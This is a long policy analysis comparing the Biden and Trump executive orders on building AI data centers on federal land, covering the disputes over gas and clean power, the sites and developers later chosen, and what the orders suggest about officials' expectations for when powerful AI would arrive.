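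Clouds make it much harder. On a day when panels produce half as much, 5 GW of panels would supply 13 GWh, about half of what the site needs. To get through several such days on solar alone, the site would need about 10 GW of panels, and half of their output would be wasted on clear days. Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365* describes Ember's model of a full year, which used real weather data. In that model, a Las Vegas site with 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries could get 97 percent of the way to a constant gigawatt. The missing 3 percent equals about 11 days of the site's use. Ember thought that closing the gap with more panels and batteries would probably be uneconomical. In cloudy Birmingham, the same equipment would get only 62 percent of the way.

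The order made no allowance for hours when clean power fell short, although the departments might have written one into the leases. Without one, the company would have needed another clean source for cloudy weeks or had to slow its computing.

For a developer in a hurry, the price of electricity mattered much less than how soon it would be available. Ember put the price of electricity from the Las Vegas system at $104 per megawatt-hour. IFP had assumed an ordinary industrial price of $90, at which powering one H100 chip costs about $550 a year. The chip and its share of the data center cost about $11,250 a year. Paying Ember's price would add less than $90 a year per chip. An American project might cost more than Ember estimated, and the estimate doesn't include the last 3 percent of the power, but even doubling the electricity bill would raise the total cost of the data center by only about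 5 percent.

### The dispute over gas

Fist and Datta thought the clean power rule was one of the order's main mistakes. Gas counted as clean only if the plant captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide over the year and stored it permanently. Fist told ChinaTalk that companies couldn't get this technology working in time. IFP's explanation was that suppliers of carbon capture equipment won't expand without firm orders, and customers won't order until the suppliers are ready. In practice the rule shut out ordinary gas plants, which IFP expected to be the main source of new power in the near term.

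A developer could still have installed gas turbines as a backup, but only if it also paid for enough clean power to cover every hour. The order ruled out a compromise that several tech companies were using, in which they ran new data centers on fossil fuels and promised to add clean power to the grid later.

Neither Fist nor Datta was very enthusiastic about gas. Fist expected it to be largely obsolete within about ten years. Datta warned that people underestimated the financial risk, because AI chips last around four years while a gas plant can take twenty to pay for itself. A developer that moves to a better site when it replaces its chips may be left with a plant nobody needs. IFP wanted the government to support every kind of power, with gas, solar and batteries first, then geothermal and small nuclear reactors.

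IFP's own figures also give reason to doubt that gas could have met the deadline. IFP wrote that companies could build an efficient gas plant in as little as three years, so a company that won a federal site in June 2025 and started on its power plant immediately would have finished in mid-2028 at the earliest. Smaller turbines are quicker to install, and some developers used them, but the biggest turbine maker, GE Vernova, was already reported to be sold out past 2030.

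Della Rocca thought clean sources could supply much of the electricity. He told ChinaTalk that solar farms, which are quick to build, can provide steady power when paired with batteries. He thought conventional geothermal could help by 2028 if companies looked for suitable underground reservoirs while they built their data centers. He also wanted AI companies to become the reliable customers that the geothermal industry needed to attract investment.

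Della Rocca said no single power source would be enough. He said conventional geothermal could supply fewer gigawatts than the newer, enhanced kind, which he mostly expected after 2028, and that solar and batteries could be hard to scale up in some places. One reason is land. At around six acres per megawatt, a common rule of thumb, the 6 GW of panels in Ember's example would cover more than 50 square miles, and that much land might not be available near a suitable site.

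On speed, Fist and Datta had the better argument. A developer that could use any source of power had more ways to open by the end of 2027 than one limited to clean power. Della Rocca's plan could work at a sunny site with plenty of federal land nearby, but probably not at six sites around the country. The clean-power rule also weakened the security terms, because every developer that chose private land in order to use gas avoided those terms as well. If the priority was to protect model weights, attaching a condition that would drive away the companies with the most valuable weights was a mistake. The rule made sense if the priority was to stop AI from raising emissions, but like the security terms, it applied only to the companies that accepted the deal.

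### Gas turbines and geothermal plants since 2025

Gas turbines have become harder to get. GE Vernova reported that its backlog, which includes reservations as well as firm orders, grew from 55 to 62 GW in the third quarter of 2025. The backlog reached 83 GW by the end of that year. By July 2026 it was 116 GW, and the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

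Some of the largest AI sites, including xAI's first site in Memphis, used gas to open quickly, which supports Fist and Datta's view of what developers needed. But allowing gas on federal land would mainly have helped companies that already had turbines or a place in the queue for them. Other companies would have needed the government to move them up the queue, as IFP proposed.

Enhanced geothermal has arrived slightly earlier than Della Rocca expected, although on a small scale. Fervo connected the first unit of its Cape Station plant in Utah to the grid on September 24, 2026. *Fervo brings the first, next-gen geothermal power to the grid* (Blum 2026) treated this as the technology's debut, though Fervo's small pilot project in Nevada had already been supplying heat to an existing power plant. Fervo says the Cape Station unit produces 33 megawatts and took 23 months to build, and it thinks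 it can now build others in 18. It expects to add two more units by January 1, 2027, bringing the total to about 100 megawatts, and another 400 megawatts in 2028.

If Fervo keeps to that schedule, the whole plant will be able to supply half the power a 1 GW data center needs. Supplying all the power would take 30 units like the first. IFP thought the American drilling industry could easily drill enough wells for 5 GW in five years. The industry has the rigs and the workers, but so far investors have paid for far fewer wells.

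It is also too early to know how well the plant will perform over time. Barnard (2026), in *Fervo Has Reached Commercial Scale. What Has It Established?*, found that Cape Station had generated 726 megawatt-hours by the end of September, less than a day's worth at full output. The Nevada pilot has a longer record. Engineers had estimated its peak at 3.5 megawatts, but by Fervo's own modeling it averaged 2.1 over more than 614 days of production, or about 1.4 after subtracting the electricity its equipment used. The water from its wells cooled from 173°C to 167°C in the six months to May 2026. The pilot used short, closely spaced wells as an experiment, so Cape Station may do better. Barnard, who had doubted that the technology could grow this fast, now thinks the open question is what its electricity will cost over the life of a plant.

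Buyers seem willing to take that risk. Fervo has signed binding contracts for 1,054 megawatts, including 396 for Google that it is due to start delivering in 2028.

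## What happened to the federal sites after Biden left office

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, a 2023 order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He left the January 2025 order in force until July 23, when he revoked it with Executive Order 14318 (the July 2025 order). His administration still pursued AI data centers on federal land, and by late 2026 the Department of Energy and the Army had picked developers for five sites, later than Biden had wanted and on very different terms.

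### Six months under Trump

No official seems to have said publicly why Trump kept the January 2025 order for so long. The most likely reason is that his energy secretary, Chris Wright, wanted much the same thing. In February 2025, Wright traveled with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government had enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs. There Wright announced the start of "Manhattan Project Two." The United States could "lose this race in many ways if we don't get energy right," he said, according to Data Center Frontier's *U.S. Advances AI Data Center Push with RFI for Infrastructure* (2025). Sullivan had given almost the same warning four months earlier.

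At first, the Department of Energy also stayed close to Biden's schedule. Biden had wanted it to announce sites and invite proposals by March 31. On April 3 it named 16 possible sites (Department of Energy, *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025) and asked for responses by May 7. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) kept nearly the same target dates for construction and operation as Biden's order.

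But the department was only asking for ideas, so no company could win a lease by responding. Utility Dive noted that the request resembled Biden's order but did not require clean power. The request left out the part of Biden's plan that Trump was most likely to dislike, although the clean power rule was still in force and the department could still have added the requirement when it invited bids.

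This may have been partly momentum. Biden had told the department to find sites by the end of February, and many of the civil servants who started the search in January were presumably still working on it in April. Keeping the order also constrained Trump little, since nobody could enforce its deadlines. He revoked it on the day his administration published its own AI strategy, which gave him something to replace it with.

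The White House justified the revocation in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), which said Biden's order would have burdened data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements." The complaint about climate was fair, because the clean power rule was the hardest term to meet, but the one about DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) was a stretch, since none of the lease terms concerned diversity. The closest things in the order were a preference for sites where air pollution posed no unusual cancer risk, credit for union agreements, and help for small applicants. The White House didn't mention model testing or the protection of model weights, although the revocation ended those requirements too.

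### The two orders compared

Trump's order, printed in the Federal Register, is four pages long and differs from Biden's on nearly every term except the basic offer of land.

| Subject | Biden, January 2025 | Trump, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | Data centers able to develop a frontier model, on federal sites | AI data centers needing over 100 megawatts of new power, plus their power supply and equipment factories, on any land |
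| Opening date | End of 2027 | None |
| Energy | New clean power to match use in every hour | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal named; no clean power rule |
| Environmental review | A general study for all sites; more exclusions | More exclusions; usually no review for federal aid below half of a project's cost |
| Money | Companies pay all costs | Loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
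| Labor | Wages, apprenticeships and union agreements help applicants win | No terms |
| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No terms |
| Security of model weights | Government security standards | No terms |
| Investors | Companies report them; secretaries can limit their role | No terms |

Biden's program was for sites where a company could train one of the best models in the world. Trump's covers any data center that needs more than 100 megawatts to train or run AI models. A hundred megawatts is a small fraction of the capacity of the largest sites in 2026.

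A project can also qualify if its sponsor commits $500 million, if it protects national security, or if any of four cabinet secretaries designates it. These routes hardly matter for data centers, because the order defines a data center project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts, which is already enough to qualify. They matter more for suppliers, such as a factory that makes gas turbines.

The order names equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, along with any other "dispatchable baseload" source, meaning one that can run steadily and that operators can turn up when needed. It doesn't name solar or wind. A data center that ran on solar power could still qualify because of its size, but the solar farm itself might not. The order includes gas, as Fist and Datta wanted, and keeps nuclear and geothermal power, which Della Rocca had favored for the longer term.

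Trump did less about Fist's other complaint, the NEPA review required to lease federal land. He gave agencies ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help data centers, and asked for new ones. He also wanted a single review under the Endangered Species Act to cover ten years of common construction work. But the agency still has to study the effects of each lease unless an exclusion applies.

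Projects on private land got a bigger concession. A federal loan or grant can also trigger a NEPA review, but the July 2025 order directs agencies to presume that it doesn't if the aid covers less than half of a project's cost. A company could therefore borrow a few billion dollars from the government, build on its own land, and probably skip the review that a company on federal land would face. The order may have made federal land less attractive to developers in a hurry.

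Biden had made companies pay the full cost of their projects, while Trump told the Department of Commerce to start an initiative to help finance them. In February 2026, the Department of Energy also closed a $26.5 billion loan package for the utilities Georgia Power and Alabama Power, which should add more than 16 GW of generation, according to the department's *Powering America's AI Future*. The added generation will serve all the utilities' customers, so it's hard to say how much of the loan is for AI.

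Trump's order does not include the security terms. A department could still write some of them into a particular lease, and the Army would have good reason to if it kept military data at a site. But IFP had wanted federal help to depend on a company's security, and under Trump's order a company gets the same help whether its security is good or bad.

### The Department of Energy's sites

Within days of the new order, the Department of Energy chose four of its 16 sites to offer to developers: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and a closed uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. It asked for bids that autumn, and a year later two of the four had developers.

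At Oak Ridge, the department offered one parcel of 95 acres and another of 150, more than half of which was in a national historical park. It received proposals by the December 1 deadline but was turning them down by August 2026, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A spokesman said only that the department was concentrating on sites in Ohio and Kentucky for now. The two surrounding counties were introducing two-year bans on data centers, but the bans didn't cover the city of Oak Ridge. The department doesn't appear to have announced a developer for Idaho.

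In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes plans for a 1 GW data center with 2 GW of on-site power, generated from gas at first and later by advanced nuclear reactors.

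A week later, the department announced that the investment firm Brookfield would develop a 1.8 GW campus at Paducah. NextEra would power it with 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The project would cost more than $100 billion, and the companies expect to finish it in 2031, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Kentucky's utility regulators still had to approve the power agreement. The site already has transmission lines, water and fiber-optic cables, but it is contaminated. The department expects the cleanup to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (ABC News, 2026).

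### The ten-gigawatt campus in Ohio

The largest project is at the Portsmouth Site, another former enrichment plant, near Piketon, Ohio. The department hadn't chosen this site in July 2025, but on March 20, 2026, Wright and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick broke ground there with SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank. SB Energy plans 10 GW of data centers, twice the size Chhabra had forecast for a single site, and 10 GW of new power plants. Gas plants would supply 9.2 GW of that power, funded by $33.3 billion of Japanese money that Trump had secured in a trade agreement, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

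OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease about 8 GW of the campus for 20 years. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reported for the Ohio public broadcaster WOUB that the first 800 MW should be ready in 2028 and will run mainly on power from the existing grid, while construction continues through 2032. Della Rocca had thought existing grid connections were the quickest way to power a federal site, and the timing of the first phase supports his view.

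The first buildings may not be on federal land. In March, the plan was to start on 189 acres of the old plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). About two months later, SB Energy applied for a state permit to build on private land nearby (Forster, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, 2026). By August, its applications covered just over 1,000 acres of private land, with room for several data centers and power plants. The company had options to buy the land and hoped to start building in October.

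The company hasn't publicly explained its reasons in detail. However, the federal land needs cleaning up, and building on private land may require fewer federal approvals. If SB Energy does start there, the government's biggest contribution to the first phase will be something other than land, such as help arranging financing.

Building on private land also involved delays. In November, SB Energy halved the area in its permit application because of concerns about cultural sites (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). On November 18, the county commissioners approved an outline of terms finished at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The nonbinding outline, published by Pike County (2026), would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years. In return, the company would pay local governments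 and schools $1.5 billion if it built all 17 planned buildings.

It is also unclear whether the federal lease has been signed. In March, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that it "is leasing" the land to a company affiliated with SB Energy. But in August, as Pounds reported, the department still had to complete and sign leases for both Portsmouth and Paducah. It doesn't seem to have announced signing either since then.

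Trump's order didn't repeat Biden's condition on electricity prices, but his officials care about prices too, and the condition has returned in a different form. Under what Trump calls the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, data center companies are to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need, so that households don't. SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines in Ohio and to help fund the cleanup of the site.

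### Military land

The Army's first two deals are further along than its plans elsewhere. In late March 2026, it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne for 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, according to 李's *以土地换算力*, a Chinese article based partly on Financial Times reporting. The Army then entered exclusive negotiations with each company. The companies would pay to build, run and eventually remove the data centers, and would give the Army computing power instead of cash for the land.

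The Army's Fort Bliss project is due to open in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and its Dugway project in fiscal year 2029. Fort Bliss is the only project here that might open before Biden's deadline, but it's much smaller than the sites he had in mind. Each Army project would cost about $2 billion, which would pay for about 67 megawatts at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt. If the $2 billion doesn't include chips, each site could be a few times larger, but still well under a gigawatt.

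The Air Force started earlier but has made less progress. In 2025 it invited bids for land at five bases, including Edwards in California and Robins in Georgia, and then looked for partners at three more in Alaska. 李 reported that most of the military's newer projects were still at the bidding or evaluation stage, without formal contracts.

The Army has since widened its search. A call for ideas that also covered manufacturing drew 200 proposals (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*). In November 2026, the Army offered 25-year leases on land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg, Fort Hood and Joint Base Lewis-McChord, with a deadline of January 18, 2027. It wants power plants most, because bases need reliable electricity whatever happens to AI. Companies can propose a power plant with or without a data center, but the Army will reject a data center without a power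 plant (Cook, 2026, *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*).

These projects may also meet more resistance than Biden's officials expected. Cook cited an August 2026 University of Pennsylvania poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. Opposition had risen sharply in four months. Shortly before the Army's offer, a veterans' group called for a pause on data centers on public land.

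### Biden's deadlines and the actual dates

| Biden's deadline | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Identify three sites per department | Energy named 16 on April 3, 2025; the Air Force offered five bases later that year |
| March 31, 2025 | Invite proposals | Energy asked for ideas in April 2025 and for bids from September to November |
| June 30, 2025 | Announce winners | Portsmouth, Fort Bliss and Dugway in March 2026; Savannah River and Paducah in July 2026 |
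| December 31, 2025 | Issue permits for construction | SB Energy was still changing a state permit application in November 2026 |
| January 1, 2026 | Begin construction | Groundbreaking ceremony at Portsmouth in March 2026; SB Energy planned to start building in October |
| December 31, 2027 | Reach full capacity | Fort Bliss due to open by September 2027, Portsmouth's first phase in 2028; Paducah due for completion in 2031 |

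The Department of Energy named sites only about a month late, but it chose developers nine to thirteen months after Biden's deadline. Nothing in the record suggests that Biden's own officials would have been much faster. They would have had to do the same work and enforce more conditions. But we can't tell how his plan would have gone, since nobody tried to carry out all of it.

All three developers the Department of Energy chose plan to rely on gas, at least at first, and none has announced that it will capture the carbon dioxide. Biden's clean power rule would have ruled out their plans. This supports Fist and Datta's claim that the rule would have deterred many developers.

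But dropping the rule didn't make 2027 achievable. Biden had allowed two and a half years between choosing a company and running its site at full capacity. Paducah, which will use gas, will take about five years. By July 2026, gas turbines were so scarce that a developer without any on order was unlikely to get large ones quickly. The 800 megawatts at Portsmouth should arrive sooner because they don't depend on new gas plants.

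### Why Trump kept the idea

One explanation is that officials in both administrations saw the same need. Trump dropped Biden's chip export rule, clean power rule and model testing requirement, but kept the offer of federal land. Wright's warning in February 2025 was nearly the same as Sullivan's, apart from the word "clean." The need was also real, since companies spent tens of billions of dollars of their own on gigawatt-scale sites on private land while officials were still choosing developers.

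Another explanation is that the same companies pressed both administrations. Altman attended Biden's roundtable in September 2024, and OpenAI then gave officials its paper on 5 GW campuses. Five months later, Brockman was in Oak Ridge with Trump's energy secretary, and by August 2026 OpenAI had a deal for most of the Portsmouth campus. Nvidia, also at the roundtable, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and helping to guarantee its financing. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of about $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease the campus. Smith also reported that Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would get the power there, which gave companies a strong reason to stay on good terms with him.

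The changes between the two orders also fit this explanation. Trump's order removed most of companies' obligations to the government and added public money. It tells the Departments of Energy and the Interior to consult industry before offering sites, and to consult the Department of Commerce about which companies should get them.

But Trump had his own reasons to drop the climate and labor terms, whatever OpenAI or Nvidia wanted. Most of the developers his officials chose, including SoftBank, Brookfield, Amentum, Carlyle and CyrusOne, weren't at Biden's roundtable. The companies also didn't get everything they might have wanted, since they are supposed to pay for their own power plants.

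The two explanations are also hard to separate, because officials learned about the need largely from the companies. A second administration accepting a forecast from the same companies adds little independent evidence that the forecast is right.

The land program probably survived because both administrations saw the need for electricity, and its terms became so generous partly because of the companies' interests. Neither reason explains very well why the terms protecting model weights disappeared. Trump's officials talked about a race with China at least as much as Biden's did, and a stolen model would help China in that race. They may have thought companies would protect their models anyway, or they may have removed the security terms along with the rest of Biden's order without considering them separately.

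## What the orders show about when officials expected powerful AI

Biden gave no date for powerful AI in either the October 2024 memorandum or the January 2025 order. We therefore have to infer what his officials expected from the policies they chose, and then compare that inference with what they said.

The January 2025 order has three plausible explanations. Officials may have expected powerful AI within a few years and wanted the United States to be ready (the expectation explanation). They may have been unsure when it would come and issued the order in case it came soon (the insurance explanation). Or they may mainly have wanted new industry, clean power plants and a legacy for Biden, with AI companies supplying the sense of urgency (the industry explanation).

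Expecting powerful AI and insuring against the possibility differ only in how likely an official thinks it is. An official who sees a 70 percent chance of powerful AI by 2029 expects it, and one who sees a 15 percent chance doesn't, but both might want data centers built. The industry explanation could hold even if officials never thought about powerful AI.

### The wording of the order

The text in the Federal Register doesn't mention AGI or name any ability that would count as a turning point, such as doing AI research without human help. Section 3 has 29 entries defining terms as specialized as "clean repowering" and "surplus interconnection service," but Biden defined the frontier only by comparison with the best models of the day. By that definition, there would still be a frontier in 2028 even if AI had stopped improving in 2025.

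The absence of the term "AGI" from the order tells us very little about when officials expected it. Leaving the term out makes the order usable under any forecast, which would suit officials who saw the order as insurance. But a lawyer working for officials who were sure about AGI would probably have left it out too, because people disagree about what counts as AGI and a lease needs terms that both sides can apply. Buchanan was still avoiding the term after he left government.

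Biden came closest to a forecast when he wrote of "powerful future systems" and of the capabilities that future frontier AI "may possess." He also wrote that AI's needs for electricity and computing were "set to surge in the years ahead," but demand can surge without AI matching skilled people at most work. He wanted the infrastructure built on "the time frame needed" to stay ahead of competitors, which ties the schedule to what rivals are doing rather than to when AI will reach a certain level.

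Biden gave agencies five principles to follow, starting with national security and leadership in AI, then economic competitiveness, clean power, low energy costs with community support, and benefits for workers. An official who read only these principles could reasonably think that AI was a large, strategically important industry that used a lot of electricity.

### How much the order alone can show

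The rush to build giant data centers is only weak evidence that officials expected powerful AI soon, as a calculation with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely, and that officials would have issued an order like this with a probability of 0.8 if they expected powerful AI soon, 0.6 if they wanted insurance in case it came soon, and 0.4 if they had industrial and climate aims.

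Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence. We multiply each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then divide each product by the total of the products (here 0.6) so that the results add up to 1.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Likelihood of the order | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
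| Insurance | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Industry | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The order makes expectation the leading explanation, but that explanation is still more likely wrong than right. The shift is modest because officials with other motives might well have issued the order too. For the order alone to raise the probability of expectation to 90 percent, the likelihoods of the order under hedging and under industrial aims would have to add up to less than 0.09. Officials with those motives would then almost never have issued such an order, which is hard to believe of a White House that had already subsidized chip factories and clean energy.

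### The order's main features

The order's details are more informative than its existence, because some of them would make sense under one explanation but be odd under another.

The target of full operation by the end of 2027 fits the idea that officials expected powerful AI soon better than anything else in the orders. An ordinary industrial program could have aimed for 2030, with a much better chance of getting transformers and power lines in time. However, officials don't seem to have based the date on a forecast of AI capabilities. Allowing a year for permits and two years for construction from January 2025 leads to December 2027, so they may have picked the earliest date that looked possible. Companies had also been talking about sites for 2028, and an official with no opinion about AI who passed on their requests would have ended up with a similar date.

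The rules protecting model weights, the model tests and the limits on investors are hard to explain as industrial policy, since an official who only wanted data centers built had little reason to make the offer less attractive. But these terms don't help much in telling whether officials expected powerful AI soon or were only guarding against the possibility, because even a small chance that a stolen model would be very dangerous is a good reason to protect it.

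The clean power rule is the best evidence for the industry explanation. Matching a data center's use with clean power in every hour made the 2027 target harder to meet, so officials convinced that the next three years would be decisive would have had reason to leave the rule out. Some smaller provisions are even harder to reconcile with that belief. The Department of Energy had 60 days to start collecting data on spare grid connections, which could have saved developers years, and the same 60 days to draft rules for reporting the greenhouse gases released in making a data center's materials. It also had to launch a voluntary challenge to cut the energy that data centers on federal sites used for cooling and other overhead to less than 10 percent of what their computers used.

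The clean power rule may have been a compromise. An official who expected powerful AI in 2028 might have accepted it to get any order at all. Climate advisers had attended the September roundtable, and the National Economic Council helped lead the task force. Sullivan had called in his October speech for building AI infrastructure in a way "consistent with our climate goals."

The list of ten nuclear sites for 2035 makes more sense if officials thought powerful AI might take another decade, or if they wanted to help the nuclear industry anyway. Someone who thinks the competition will be over by 2028 gains little from a reactor in 2035. Biden also told the departments to consider how they could support the administration's plan for expanding nuclear energy, published two months earlier, which suggests that officials had reasons to help the industry apart from AI. Still, the list doesn't rule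 out short timelines, because data centers would need electricity even after powerful AI arrived, and listing ten sites takes little effort.

Officials may have signed the order in the last week of the presidency because they wanted to leave a record, or because they thought time was short and knew they wouldn't get another chance. But officials in that much of a hurry would have tried to finish sooner than four months after the roundtable, and they would have had good reason to write something Trump would want to keep. They left in the clean power rule, which was the part he was most likely to reject.

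The next table gives rough numbers for these judgments. Each number is a guess at how likely the feature would be if the explanation at the top of the column were true and officials had decided to issue some order.

| Feature | Expectation | Insurance | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation by the end of 2027 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Protection of model weights | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Clean power in every hour | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
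| Nuclear sites for 2035 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Signing in the last week | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

If we start from 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22 and multiply by all five rows, the revised probabilities are 0.36 for expectation, 0.38 for insurance and 0.26 for industry, close to the equal probabilities we began with. The deadline and the security terms favor expectation over industry, but the other three features mostly offset them.

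The result also depends a good deal on whether the clean power rule shows what officials really cared about or was a concession made to win agreement. If it was a concession, and officials who expected powerful AI or were hedging would have accepted it half the time, both of their numbers in that row become 0.5. Expectation then rises to 0.50, with insurance at 0.35 and industry at 0.15.

This kind of calculation relies on guesses, and it has two other problems. Multiplying the rows treats the features as independent, but some probably came from the same people or the same negotiation. The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, although a security adviser, an economist and a climate adviser could all have supported the order for different reasons. In that case, there is no single answer to what officials expected.

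### A site that opens at the end of 2027

The deadline is the best evidence that officials expected powerful AI soon, but a data center that reached full capacity on December 31, 2027, might be too late if powerful AI was only two or three years away.

A company that met the target exactly could have begun a training run the next day. If the run took 116 days, roughly what Grok 3 would have needed on 100,000 chips, it would have ended in late April 2028. After a few more months of refining and testing, the model might have been in use by the autumn. Buchanan said in March 2025 that he expected extraordinarily capable systems in "the next couple of years," or by about the spring of 2027, which is before the training run would have begun. He also gave a looser estimate, that they would quite likely come during Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029, a few months after the model might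 have been in use.

This doesn't show that the drafters had longer timelines. The lease terms had to allow sites to open early, "at or below full capacity," so a company could have started using part of a site in 2027 or even 2026. Compute would also still be valuable after the first powerful systems appeared, because a country with more of it could run more copies of the same model, use them for more research, and train the next model sooner. An official who thought 2027 was dangerously late might still have chosen it, because no executive order could make anyone build a gigawatt-scale site much faster.

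Still, the order would have been most useful if powerful AI arrived between about 2028 and the early 2030s. If officials had been confident that it would come in 2026, they would have done better to concentrate on existing data centers and laboratories. They did some of this too. Sullivan said in his speech that the October 2024 memorandum made threats to the American AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority, which meant more money and staff. The memorandum also told agencies to give AI developers timely warnings about hackers and spies, but both precautions make sense on any timeline.

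### What officials put at stake

An action shows more about what a person believes when they would lose more by being wrong. Someone who buys a lottery ticket doesn't necessarily expect to win, because the ticket costs little.

It makes sense for an official to prepare for powerful AI when p × B is greater than C, where p is the probability the official gives to its arriving soon, B is what preparing would be worth if it did, and C is the cost of preparing. A decision to prepare therefore shows only that the official puts p above C ÷ B. Suppose, for illustration, that being prepared would be worth $1 trillion and that the order cost the government $100 million in staff time. The order would then be worthwhile if the chance of powerful AI arriving soon was above 1 in 10,000. If the government had instead paid for six one-gigawatt sites at $30 billion each, or $180 billion in total, the chance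 would have had to be above 18 percent.

Under Biden's order, developers would bear the costs of the data centers, and the government committed almost no federal money. The order gave agencies 180 days to work out whether any existing loan programs could help, and told the Department of Energy to consider buying transformers that it could later resell. If AI had stalled in 2026, companies would have lost money on half-empty data centers, with very little loss to taxpayers.

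The officials behind the order risked even less. They were leaving within a week, so they wouldn't have to choose the sites, defend the permits in court or explain any lack of interest in the land. Trump could cancel all of it by signing an order, as he later did. At most, they risked their reputations and their last weeks in office, which they could have spent on other work.

That is less true of the earlier steps. When the White House set up its task force in September 2024, Harris could still have won the election, and some of the same officials might have had to carry out whatever they designed. The chip export rule also risked more, because it angered foreign governments and limited the sales of one of America's most valuable companies. But Buchanan's view that chip controls make sense without any assumptions about AGI applies here too, so the rule isn't clear evidence of short timelines,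 despite those risks.

Biden could have used the Defense Production Act, as IFP proposed, which would have made other customers wait for turbines and transformers. He could also have let companies use ordinary gas plants, which would have upset his climate advisers and many of his supporters. Because of these drawbacks, either choice would have been stronger evidence that officials thought they were running out of time.

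### What officials said in office

Sullivan gave the fullest account in his speech of October 24, 2024. He said he had spent four years asking scientists, entrepreneurs and the heads of AI companies what to expect next, and that their opinions diverged. At one end of the spectrum, experts thought AI would keep improving exponentially, perhaps "well within this decade." At the other, they thought progress had leveled off or soon would, and that the important work for the foreseeable future was applying existing AI.

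He called the uncertainty about AI "unprecedented" and didn't say which experts he believed. He said his job was to make sure the government was "ready for every scenario along the spectrum," and he listed 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond.

This is a clear description of insurance from the most senior of the officials who worked on the policy, three months before Biden signed the order. It is fairly credible because Sullivan gave the skeptics a fair hearing, even though leaving them out would have helped him persuade military officers to adopt AI faster. But he was speaking in public as national security adviser, and someone in that job who privately expected powerful AI by 2028 might well have kept it to himself.

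He sounded more alarmed in January. With three days left in the job, he called the news site Axios to warn that failing to handle AI well could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative." In the resulting article, *Behind the Curtain*, he warned that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or the United States won the race. He listed wider access to lethal weapons, lost jobs and a flood of misinformation among the dangers, but added, "I personally am not an AI doomer."

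The difference between the two statements is smaller than it looks. The article's most dramatic lines, including the one about the next few years, are the reporters' paraphrases, and none of its direct quotations includes a date for powerful AI. An official can also think the next few years are critical because governments will be setting rules and building infrastructure, even if the most powerful systems come later. The article does show that Sullivan's concern went well beyond jobs and investment, so the industry explanation is a poor fit for him personally.

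Axios also summarized what Biden's senior officials had said in private. Its reporters wrote that every move was calculated to keep China from winning, and that "nothing else matters, they basically said." That claim is hard to reconcile with an order that had rules on hourly clean power and preferences for union labor. Either the reporters exaggerated or, as seems likely given how many offices took part, the officials they talked to weren't the only ones who shaped the order.

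### What they said afterward

Buchanan's March 2025 interview on The Ezra Klein Show is the best evidence for the expectation explanation. He attributed his forecast to trend lines that "looked very clear" from inside the White House, where he had no company to promote. But after giving the usual definition of AGI, he said he didn't know "that we'll quite see that in the next four years or so." He expected something like it, with remarkable breadth and better-than-human performance in some cases.

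He also described how the companies had influenced him. He said the heads of the AI labs rarely lobbied for particular policies. Mostly they told him that powerful AI was coming much sooner than he thought and that the government should get ready. They came closest to a specific request when they said they would need a lot of energy and wanted to get it in the United States. The forecast and the request for power thus came from the same people, and an official who accepted one had a reason to accept the other. The White House began paying serious attention to the energy problem in late 2023.

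Buchanan had a climate motive as well. He told Klein that he saw a "double benefit" in the January 2025 order, because AI companies were willing to pay extra for clean energy and could help bring down the cost of new sources such as geothermal. He liked the clean power rule even though he expected very capable AI within a few years, which is a good reason not to treat the rule as strong evidence that officials doubted short timelines.

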